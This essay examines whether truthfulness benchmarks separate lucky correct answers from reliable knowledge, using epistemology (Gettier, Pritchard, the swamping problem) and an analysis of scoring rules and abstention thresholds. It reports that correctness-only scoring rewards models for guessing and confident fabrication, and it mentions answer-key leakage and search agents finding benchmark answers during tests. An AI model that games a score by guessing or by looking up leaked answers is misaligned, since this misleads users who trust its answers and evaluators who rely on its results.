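# Should truthfulness evaluations distinguish lucky correct answers from reliable knowledge?

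## Correct answers, lucky answers and knowledge

A factuality benchmark measures how often a language model correctly answers a set of questions with known answers. Most of these benchmarks grade only the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same credit whether it came from knowledge or chance. Philosophers since Plato have held that being right by chance is not knowledge, and this distinction affects what researchers can conclude about a model from its score.

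*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes, among its 1,000 questions, one about the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The reference answer is June 24, 1896. Suppose two models give this answer. The full date appeared several times in the first model's training text, and the model reproduces it. The second model learned only the year, and guesses "June 24" because the answer has to include a day and month. Both models receive full credit for the question.

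Real models can guess in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn. If one of the three answers had been correct, a grader who saw only that answer would have had no reason to mark it wrong.

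A model rarely guesses a birthday correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that no pattern predicts birthdays, so a model that has never seen the date cannot work it out. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) puts the chance of guessing correctly at 1 in 365, so a model that guessed a thousand birthdays would get about three right on average. Luck can add more to the score when questions have fewer plausible answers, up to half the points on a set of yes/no questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, therefore wanted the answers to their factual recall questions to be names, numbers and places rather than a plain yes or no.

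### How an answer gets its grade

The usual format comes from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Each item is a short question with a reference answer. One annotator wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, another answered it independently, and the item was kept only if the two agreed. At least one of four model responses to the question also had to be wrong, which pushed the writers toward obscure facts, such as the name of the woman a certain British linguist married in 1985. The finished set has 4,326 items, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of them are faulty.

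A second language model, the grader, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns one of three labels. "Correct" means the answer contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Incorrect" means something in the answer contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. "Not attempted" covers answers that neither give the full reference answer nor contradict it, such as "I don't know". One sample question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and advice to look it up online counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grader's labels.

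The label depends only on the text of the answer. Under the original grading instructions, "hedging and guessing are permissible" as long as the response includes the right answer and nothing in it contradicts that answer. One of their examples of a correct response names Barack Obama's daughters and adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to double check. Haas and colleagues tightened the rule so that a response offering several candidates must commit to one or count as not attempted, which means a model gains nothing by listing guesses. A single correct guess still earns full marks. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even random guesses as attempts and instructs the grader to ignore any linguistic cues in the answer. The three labels have hardly changed since 2024, and *Cortex* (2026) uses them too.

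An evaluation still has to turn the three labels into one score. Correctness-only scoring gives one point for a correct final answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Cheng and colleagues use the share of correct answers as their main measure and report others beside it. Epoch AI, a research group, reports only that share on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, and since August 27, 2026 it has added an instruction to every question that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". Models used to differ widely in how often they declined to answer, from 2% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Epoch AI sensibly wanted scores that did not depend on that habit. But the instruction makes clear that the score counts correct answers without separating lucky guesses from knowledge.

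### Truthful answers and honest ones

Truthfulness, as these benchmarks measure it, means that what the model says is true, whereas honesty means saying what one believes. Either can occur without the other. A witness who misremembers a date in good faith is honest but says something false, while a liar with bad information can tell the truth by accident.

The guessing model fits neither description well. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that comes closer. Frankfurt's liar has to know or believe something about the truth to hide it, whereas his "bullshitter" doesn't care what is true and aims only to make an impression. A model that produces "June 24" to fill a gap has no other date to hide, and its answer is true only by chance.

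The wording of an answer often doesn't reveal such guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a full and a stripped version. The full version might ask which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The stripped version asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" and kept the same answer key. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the stripped questions. They answered the rest, and 48% of those answers matched the key. Not every match was pure luck, because some stripped questions still pointed strongly toward one answer. But a model had to supply the missing subject itself to answer, and only 5.7% of the answers first mentioned an assumption or the missing context.

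Phrases such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 16.4% of the correct answers to stripped questions, compared with 8.2% of the correct answers to full ones. The models hedged more when filling in missing information, but more than four in five of these correct answers still contained no hedge. Across all answers, the degree of hedging separated right from wrong with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person or grader reading a single answer usually can't tell from its tone whether the model had any basis for it.

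### Luck that survives good reasons

A blind guess that happens to be correct is clearly not knowledge. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates argues that a jury also lacks knowledge if it reaches the right verdict through clever rhetoric or hearsay. The traditional account excludes such cases by requiring justification, so a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, most epistemologists accepted some version of this account until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples.

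In one of them, which the encyclopedia retells with slight changes, Smith is waiting for a job interview. She sees Nelson count the coins from Nelson's own pocket, ten in all, and put them back. She also overhears the boss say on the phone that Nelson will get the job. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke. Smith will get the job, and by chance she also has ten coins in her pocket. Her conclusion is true, and she believes it because she validly inferred it from evidence most people would trust. Even so, the usual verdict is that she did not know it, because the coins in her own pocket made it true and she never considered them.

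Gettier's cases showed that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, at least when the justification makes a belief probable without guaranteeing that it is true. Requiring justification that guarantees truth would rule out this kind of luck, but it would also rule out nearly everything we ordinarily take ourselves to know, because our evidence about the world almost never guarantees that a belief is true.

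Short-answer grading marks Gettier cases as correct. If asked how many coins the future employee has in her pocket, Smith will say "ten", which is the right number. Models can also get real benchmark items right by luck. Haas and colleagues ask for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which is 30 years. A model that dates both births three years too late will still get 30. Haas and colleagues classify 7.3% of their items as needing several steps of this kind, and the grader sees only the last step.

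### Two kinds of luck

A person can be lucky and still have knowledge. In 1992, Mylan Engel distinguished evidential luck, which is luck in getting the evidence, from veritic luck, which is luck in the belief's being true given that evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates evidential luck with a bank robbery in which the robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller, who happens to be looking, sees that the robber is the bank's president. She was lucky to get that evidence, but given what she saw, it is no accident that she is right, and she clearly knows who robbed the bank. Smith has veritic luck because her evidence came from a misinformed boss and a count of somebody else's coins, and her conclusion was true only by chance.

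Duncan Pritchard later restated veritic luck in terms of how the belief was formed. On his version, a belief is true by luck if it is true but would be false in nearly all similar situations where the person formed it in the same way. The condition epistemologists call safety is based on this idea. Pritchard's version suits language models better than Engel's because it is often unclear what would count as a model's "evidence" for an answer, but we can at least run the model again.

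Some philosophers think the line counts too many beliefs as knowledge. Hamid Vahid argues that luck in one's evidence can also destroy knowledge, if one could easily have ended up without justification for the belief. But Vahid's rule would imply that the teller lacks knowledge she clearly has, because she could easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer.

Settling this is useful for benchmarks made of obscure facts. Racim's birthday may appear on only a handful of web pages, and whether a given model trained on one of them is partly a matter of evidential luck, since it depends on how its developers collected text. A model that reproduces the date because it trained on such a page is in as good a position as the teller. The objection to lucky answers applies only to those that could easily have been false given how the model produced them, or whose truth is not due to any competence of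 the model's.

### Ways for a model to be right by luck

A model can get the point without the knowledge in at least five ways:

- A blind guess: with no information about the day, the model names June 24 and hits.
- A lucky random sample: a model usually draws its words at random from a range of likely ones, so it may give three different dates in three runs, and the benchmark happens to record the run with the right one.
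- A lucky wording: the model gives the right date when the question is "When was Racim born?" and a wrong one when it is "What is Racim's date of birth?"
- A shortcut that happens to work: the model names the capital as a painter's birthplace because many of the country's painters came from there, and this one did too.
- A leaked answer: the question and its reference answer were in the training data, and the model repeats them.

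Leaks are a practical concern. Epoch AI suspects that this benchmark leaked to Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models with web access can also find the answers during the test. Scale Labs reports that search agents found the datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions on three common benchmarks, including SimpleQA.

The leaked answer doesn't fit easily with the others on the list, though. A model that has memorized the answer key will give the right date every time, so it is hard to say that the answer could easily have been false. But the point it scores doesn't indicate how it would do with an artist whose birthday isn't in a benchmark.

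### What it means for a model to "believe" something

Gettier and Engel wrote about people, who have beliefs. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. DeVilling denies that they have beliefs or any other intentional states, but argues that one can still assess a model's output as a claim to knowledge, because it functions as one for the reader.

A thin, behavioral sense of "believe" and "know" is enough for discussing evaluations. A model believes that Racim's birthday is June 24 if it consistently gives that date when the question is repeated or reworded, and if its answers to related questions fit, such as how old he was on a particular day. It knows the date if that belief is also correct, and not by luck. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* already uses "belief" in roughly this way, treating incompatible answers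 to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Smith at least held a belief, but by this standard DeepSeek-V3 had none about Kalai's birthday, so a correct date on a fourth attempt would have been a correct answer without a belief behind it.

Some philosophers would deny that models have knowledge even in the thin sense. Sparrow and Flenady, whom DeVilling cites, describe AI-generated text as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it is produced without regard for how things are. If that is true of all such text, there is little that a model's knowledge could consist in. These philosophers could still accept that one model gives Racim's birthday correctly on every run and another does so once in several hundred runs, and the argument about evaluations depends only on that difference.

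Scoring only for correctness does not distinguish lucky answers from reliable knowledge. That may not matter to someone who wanted Racim's birthday and got it. But a developer or a customer usually uses the score to estimate how the model will do on questions nobody has checked, and a remembered date and a lucky guess are different evidence about that. However, telling them apart takes extra runs, extra questions and a defensible account of what counts as luck, and much of the luck may average out over a thousand items anyway.

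## How scoring rules reward guessing

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and it can reliably answer 50 but would do no better than chance on the rest. Under correctness-only scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, it gets 50 points if it answers "I don't know" to the rest. If it guesses at random instead, it gets another 12.5 right on average, which raises its expected score to 62.5, a fifth of which comes from luck.

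On every test scored this way, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues observe formally that abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about which answers might be right, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct. Even a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right earns slightly more on average than abstaining.

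Examiners have long had the same problem with students. One old remedy, formula scoring, subtracts a fraction of a point for each error so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. The penalty is 1/(k − 1) for a question with k options, or one third of a point with four options. The model in the example makes 37.5 errors, so it loses 12.5 points and its score returns to 50. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that penalize errors or once did, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

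Formula scoring removes the expected gain only from blind guesses. A student who can rule out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly and gains a ninth of a point on average. That seems fair, since ruling out an option takes some knowledge. But a short-answer question has no list of options from which to calculate a penalty. If we treat a birthday as a choice among 365 days, the penalty is 1/364 of a point, and a model that knows only the month still gains on average by making up the day.

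### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that correctness-only scoring is a large part of why language models still make things up. A model first learns to predict text, and some facts occur in that text too rarely for it to learn them reliably. In a simplified setting, they show that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. Country capitals appear often, so models rarely get them wrong.

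Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about the rare facts. But developers choose their data, methods and model versions partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give that answer no credit. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong, and none gives full credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing some invented facts.

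On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so a ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini ahead. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The original gap came from o4-mini guessing more often.

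The experiment also shows roughly how much guessing can add to a real score. Under the new instruction, the share of questions GPT-5-mini attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, and the share it answered correctly rose by about 6. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was correct, but those correct answers made up more than a quarter of its new score. Some were probably half-remembered facts rather than pure luck, but the model would normally have withheld all of them.

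Kalai and colleagues conclude that the field should change the benchmarks developers already compete on, because another specialized hallucination test would have little effect if doing well on it lowered a model's scores on all the others. The incentive they describe is real, but how strongly developers respond to it is less clear. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and Cheng and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of their factual recall questions. OpenAI and Anthropic released these cautious models even though caution lowered their accuracy.

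### Penalties with a stated threshold

The proposed fix is to add a rule to each question. Kalai and colleagues would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 75%. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

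points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the announced threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would move the break-even point to two thirds; *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes the error and uses 3.

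For the model that knows half of a four-option test, the expected scores out of 100 are:

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Score if it guesses the rest | Score if it abstains on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −275 | 50 |

Correctness-only scoring is the case t = 0, and formula scoring with four options is t = 0.25.

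The same incentive can take other forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t points for a correct answer and subtracts t for a wrong one, so the expected gain from answering is p − t. In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues prefer to give t points for abstaining and none for an error, because people find this scheme easier to follow. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

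Researchers had penalized errors before, but mostly without telling the model. The model then has to guess how cautious to be, and harsher penalties favor more cautious models. If the question states the threshold, the best policy at every threshold is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check for it by comparing correct answers and errors across thresholds, without asking the model for confidence percentages.

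In 2026 Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test whether the scoring rule would favor a simple method for reducing false answers in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. With ordinary questions and correctness-only scoring, the method lowered every model's score, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro.

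Grok 4 lost 13 of its 49 points, over a quarter of its correct answers, because it had answered correctly in one run and given a response it classified as inconsistent in another. A single run would not have shown the disagreement.

Under scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double check, even though the questions stated the rule. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. An announced penalty creates an incentive to abstain, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, it doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

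Models also react to how the rule is worded. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with thresholds from 0 to 100%. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. A low score under a stated threshold may therefore mean that a model misjudged its chances, or just that it ignored the instruction.

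Two other papers help separate these explanations. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the size of the penalty, so any change in behavior must come from the penalty's size. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes prompts that state the same 75% rule as a penalty for errors, a reward for abstaining, and a plain instruction with no points.

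Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. They also acknowledge that the three outcomes do not cover a reply such as "I would guess June", which may be more useful than either an unqualified answer or a refusal.

### How current benchmarks treat "I don't know"

SimpleQA's summary metric, the F-score, partly accounts for abstention. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right scores 30. A model that abstains more often but is right on 80% of its attempts needs only about 18.5% of all questions correct to reach the same score.

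The F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. One more answer raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. This incentive is stronger than the one Wei and colleagues warned about, which was that a model scoring below 50% always gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. They suggested a fixed penalty for each error instead, which removes this loophole. With a penalty of 9 points, a model needs more than 90% of its attempts to be correct to finish above zero, and none of the models they tested in 2024 managed it.

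Cheng and colleagues report three figures for the factual recall questions on the FACTS leaderboard. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answered correctly, attempted accuracy leaves out the questions it declined, and the hedging rate is the share it declined. OpenAI's o3 beats GPT-5 on accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%, but o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. GPT-5 leads on attempted accuracy, 64.3% to 58.2%. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5 would score about 25 points per 100 questions and o3 about 16.

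Accuracy rewards guessing, but a leaderboard that ranked models by attempted accuracy alone would reward them for declining to answer. A model could answer one easy question correctly, decline everything else and score 100%. Attempted accuracy is useful when read alongside the hedging rate.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a penalty for wrong answers in its main score. The benchmark, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a refusal counts as zero. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5.

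When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored slightly above zero. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points and that only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score. Models have improved a great deal since then. In the autumn 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version is harder for most models because it drops questions that had become too easy.

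Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since its net score is 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. So Claude Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points if only correct answers counted, but it trails by eight when each error subtracts a point. If each error subtracted three points and both models gave the same answers, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 close to zero. A model told about the harsher penalty might decline to answer more often.

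Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. This rate has to be read alongside accuracy, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

Kalai and colleagues proposed ranking models at several announced thresholds, but none of these leaderboards does so. AA-Omniscience comes closest, with one fixed penalty. Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified announces its rule, but it calls the test a guessing game, which sets the threshold at zero.

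### Calibration

A threshold works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, it rains on about 30% of the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. We can learn almost nothing about calibration from one rainy day or one answer. An answer given with 75% confidence is either right or wrong, so we would need something like a hundred such answers to see whether about 75 of them were correct.

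Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and the models consistently overstated it. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared to how often it was correct. More frequent answers were more often right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy.

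Overconfidence can lower a model's score under a threshold. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on a group of questions, but it gets only 60% of them right. With t = 0.75, it will answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points per question, because 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing any of the answers. One that picks randomly among four options and reports 25% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model gives a false answer to every question, each with 0% confidence, and has no calibration error.

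Calibration can also hide the difference between stable and lucky answers. Two models could each give 100 answers with 75% confidence and get 75 right. One might give the same answers every time, 75 of them remembered facts and 25 fixed mistakes. The other might have a 75% chance of answering each question correctly every time it is asked. Their calibration is identical, but each correct answer from the second model could easily have been wrong. Repeating the questions would show which model's answers change.

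### Guesses that still earn the point

A penalty discourages a guess only when the model gives it a low chance of being right. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which has learned only the year of Mohammed Racim's birth, wrongly estimates a 90% chance that its full date is correct. Under a 75% threshold it will answer, and if it happens to answer June 24, it earns the full point. The same overconfidence will lose it 3 points on most other birthdays, so luck may average out well enough for its total to be a fair summary. But the result for this item doesn't show that the answer was lucky.

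Better calibration would remove that kind of mistake, but it wouldn't help with a shortcut that usually works. Suppose a model always names the capital as the birthplace of a country's painters, and nine in ten of those in the benchmark were born there. The model can accurately report 90% confidence, so with a threshold of 75% it scores best by answering. It earns a point for each painter born in the capital, though it has no information about any of them individually. Raising the threshold to 95% would make abstaining score better than using the shortcut, but it would also discourage the model from giving a birthplace it has learned but has only 90% confidence in.

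## Whether a reliable answer is worth more than a correct one

The best argument for scoring only correctness is that some correct answers are lucky, but this doesn't matter. Luck averages out over many questions, so the score still shows how often a model will be right. And a user who receives a true answer is no worse off if the model got it by luck. If both claims hold, testing for luck would take more work without providing any information we need.

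### Luck averages out

A model has some chance of being right on each item, which may be close to 1 for a fact it has learned well and 1 in 365 for a birthday it has never seen. Its expected score is the average of these chances. In any single run, lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out. If the answers are independent of one another, luck typically moves a score on 1,000 items by about 1.5 percentage points, and a score on SimpleQA's 4,326 items by less than one.

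Repeated tests support this. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each model five times on questions about Scrum, a way of organizing software projects, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty models the same questions in several wordings. The models' average scores across all the wordings ranked them in almost the same order as their scores on the benchmark's own wording.

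Averaging doesn't remove the points that guessing adds. But a defender of correctness-only scoring can reply that those points belong in the score, because a user who asks similar questions will get the lucky correct answers too. Suppose a correct answer is worth v to the user, an error costs c, and the model answers every question, with an overall chance p of being right. Then the average question is worth

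pv − (1 − p)c

to the user. Nothing in the formula depends on how the model arrived at its answers. A buyer comparing two such models needs to know p, and the score estimates it.

### A true answer is no worse for being lucky

The other claim is much older. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa, a city in northern Greece, with a man who has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Socrates says the second man is "just as good a guide" as long as his opinion is correct. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than correct opinion.

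Linda Zagzebski gives a modern version in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003). We value reliable espresso machines because we value good espresso, but a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Zagzebski uses this example against reliabilism, which roughly defines knowledge as true belief from a reliable source. If true beliefs are like espresso, reliabilism can't explain why knowledge is worth more than a lucky true belief. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.

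*In Defence of Swamping* (Dutant, 2013) outlines a more radical conclusion, that knowledge only seems to be worth more than a merely true belief. On this view, people confuse a belief's value with its expected value, which is what they could expect it to be worth before finding out whether it was true.

One everyday use of "know" also fits correctness-only scoring. In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) borrow an example in which someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. We would count everyone who has the information, wherever they got it. One could argue that a factuality benchmark counts what a model knows in this weak sense. Blind guesses still wouldn't qualify, since the guesser doesn't believe the answer, but most other lucky answers would.

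### Two models with the same score

Two models with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose model A has learned the answers to 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. It gets those right every time and always fails the other 400. Model B has a 60% chance of answering any item correctly each time we ask. Both score about 60%. If we ask every question five times, A is right all five times on 600 items and B on about 78, because 0.6⁵ is about 0.078.

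| Items out of 1,000 | Model A | Model B (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 600 | 600 |
| Right on both of two tries | 600 | 360 |
| Right on at least one of two tries | 600 | 840 |
| Right on all five tries | 600 | 78 |
| Right on at least three of five tries | 600 | 683 |
| Right on at least one of five tries | 600 | 990 |

B can be more useful than A. A user who can easily check answers and try again will eventually get nearly all 1,000 correct answers from B, but never more than 600 from A. Even without checking, taking B's most common answer out of five would raise its score to at least 68%, while A's would stay at 60%.

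Real models fall between A and B. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate a scientific simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on 200 questions. The model answered 118 of the questions (59%) correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. That share would be zero for A and about 84% for B.

Faghih and colleagues found real pairs that resemble A and B, although they reworded the questions instead of repeating them. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from Meta, had almost the same average on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The share of questions answered correctly in all five wordings was 10 points higher for Llama 3, but the share answered correctly in at least one wording was 9.3 points higher for Llama 3.1. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of pairs. Most of these reversals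 were small, though, and each model led by more than two points on one of the measures in only 11 pairs.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to trust a particular answer. Suppose a model correctly gave the maximum dose of some drug on a test. If it is like A, it will be right again tomorrow, but if it is like B, it has a 60% chance, the same as on an item it got wrong. The recorded result can even be misleading. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues found that for the median model, the benchmark's result on 15.3% of questions disagreed with the result for most wordings of the same question.

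The distinction also matters when users choose which topics to rely on a model for. If A's 600 known items fill six topics out of ten, its user can rely on it for those six and look elsewhere for the rest, whereas B is equally unreliable on all ten. Ordinary scores broken down by topic would be enough to show this. But if A's known items are spread evenly, both models score about 60% on every topic, and only repeating the questions shows that A answers some of them reliably.

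How much reliability matters also depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a system that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output. The same system may be unacceptable if it acts on its own.

The average is enough for many other decisions, such as ranking models, tracking progress from year to year, or choosing a model to answer many different questions when each error would do similar harm. A report that needs answers to five different questions, drawn at random, will be entirely correct about 8% of the time with either model. A and B differ in practice only when the same question, or a very similar one, comes up again, which happens constantly when many people use one model or a business runs the same task every day.

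### What a correct answer predicts

Goldman and Olsson answer the swamping problem by updating the trip to Larissa. A driver comes to two forks in the road and relies on a navigation system at each. In one version the system is reliable, and in the other it is unreliable but happens to be right at the first fork. The driver has the same true belief at that fork either way, but is more likely to be right at the second with the reliable system. They argue that knowledge is worth more than a lucky true belief because it makes further true beliefs of a similar kind more likely.

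This holds only if similar problems come up again, the same method is available, the person is likely to use it, and a method that is reliable in one case is also reliable in similar ones. The first three conditions usually hold for users of language models, who ask similar questions repeatedly, have access to the same model until its developer replaces it, and tend to go back to a tool that seemed to work. The last condition is less certain, since a model may give the correct date under one wording of a question but not under another.

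Goldman and Olsson admit that on their account knowledge is normally, but not always, worth more than mere true belief. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that this makes the value of knowledge depend on contingent regularities about the future rather than on the nature of knowledge. Other critics argue that a reliable source indicates that more true beliefs are coming but doesn't make the present belief more valuable.

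These objections are serious for a theory of knowledge, but they matter little here. People test a model to find out how it will do later, so an indication is all they need. Dutant's distinction also helps the evaluator, because a user has to rely on expected value until they find out whether an answer is true. Zagzebski's coffee drinker can taste the espresso, but someone who asks a model for Mohammed Racim's birthday usually can't tell a right date from a wrong one.

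The swamping principle may also have an implausible consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, Carter and Jarvis argue that if reliability adds nothing to a belief that is already true, it should also add nothing to one that is already false. Justification would then never make a belief better. Dutant argues that this objection fails.

Plato's answer is close to Goldman and Olsson's. In the *Meno*, Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions are as useful as knowledge while they stay, but they don't stay long unless reasoning ties them down and turns them into knowledge. A model that gives June 24 today and July 3 tomorrow has the same problem.

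Goldman and Olsson also suggest a psychological explanation, which is that people come to value reliable processes for their own sake because they usually lead to true beliefs, much as we value good motives even when they achieve nothing. This may explain why a lucky answer seems second-rate, but it doesn't give a buyer a reason to pay for a better test.

### Picking out good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Edward Craig (1990) argues that people need a concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, explain the idea with an imaginary small community whose members depend on one another for information. A villager who wonders whether a tiger is coming needs someone who is honest, within reach and likely enough to be right. The villager also needs a way to recognize that person, such as seeing who is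 at the top of a tree.

At this stage nobody cares whether the informant is right by luck. The concept becomes stricter once people recommend informants to others. The recommender doesn't know how much each listener has at stake, so the ideal becomes an informant who would satisfy even a very demanding inquirer, one who won't accept an informant who is right by luck.

Published benchmark scores serve much the same purpose as these recommendations. Someone with one casual question may care as little as the villager whether a correct answer was lucky. But a public score also reaches people who will act on the model's answers without checking them. On Craig's account, the makers of public benchmarks therefore have more reason to measure reliability than a company running a private test for a purpose it understands well.

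People sometimes say that someone knows something without meaning to recommend that person as a source. Mikkel Gerken's example is the remark that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the sun. Other philosophers think the main purpose of the word "know" is to signal that an inquiry can stop. Kusch and McKenna reply that a concept can have several functions. The dispute makes little difference to evaluations, because a user deciding whether to stop checking also needs to know how far to trust the answer.

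### Saying only what one knows

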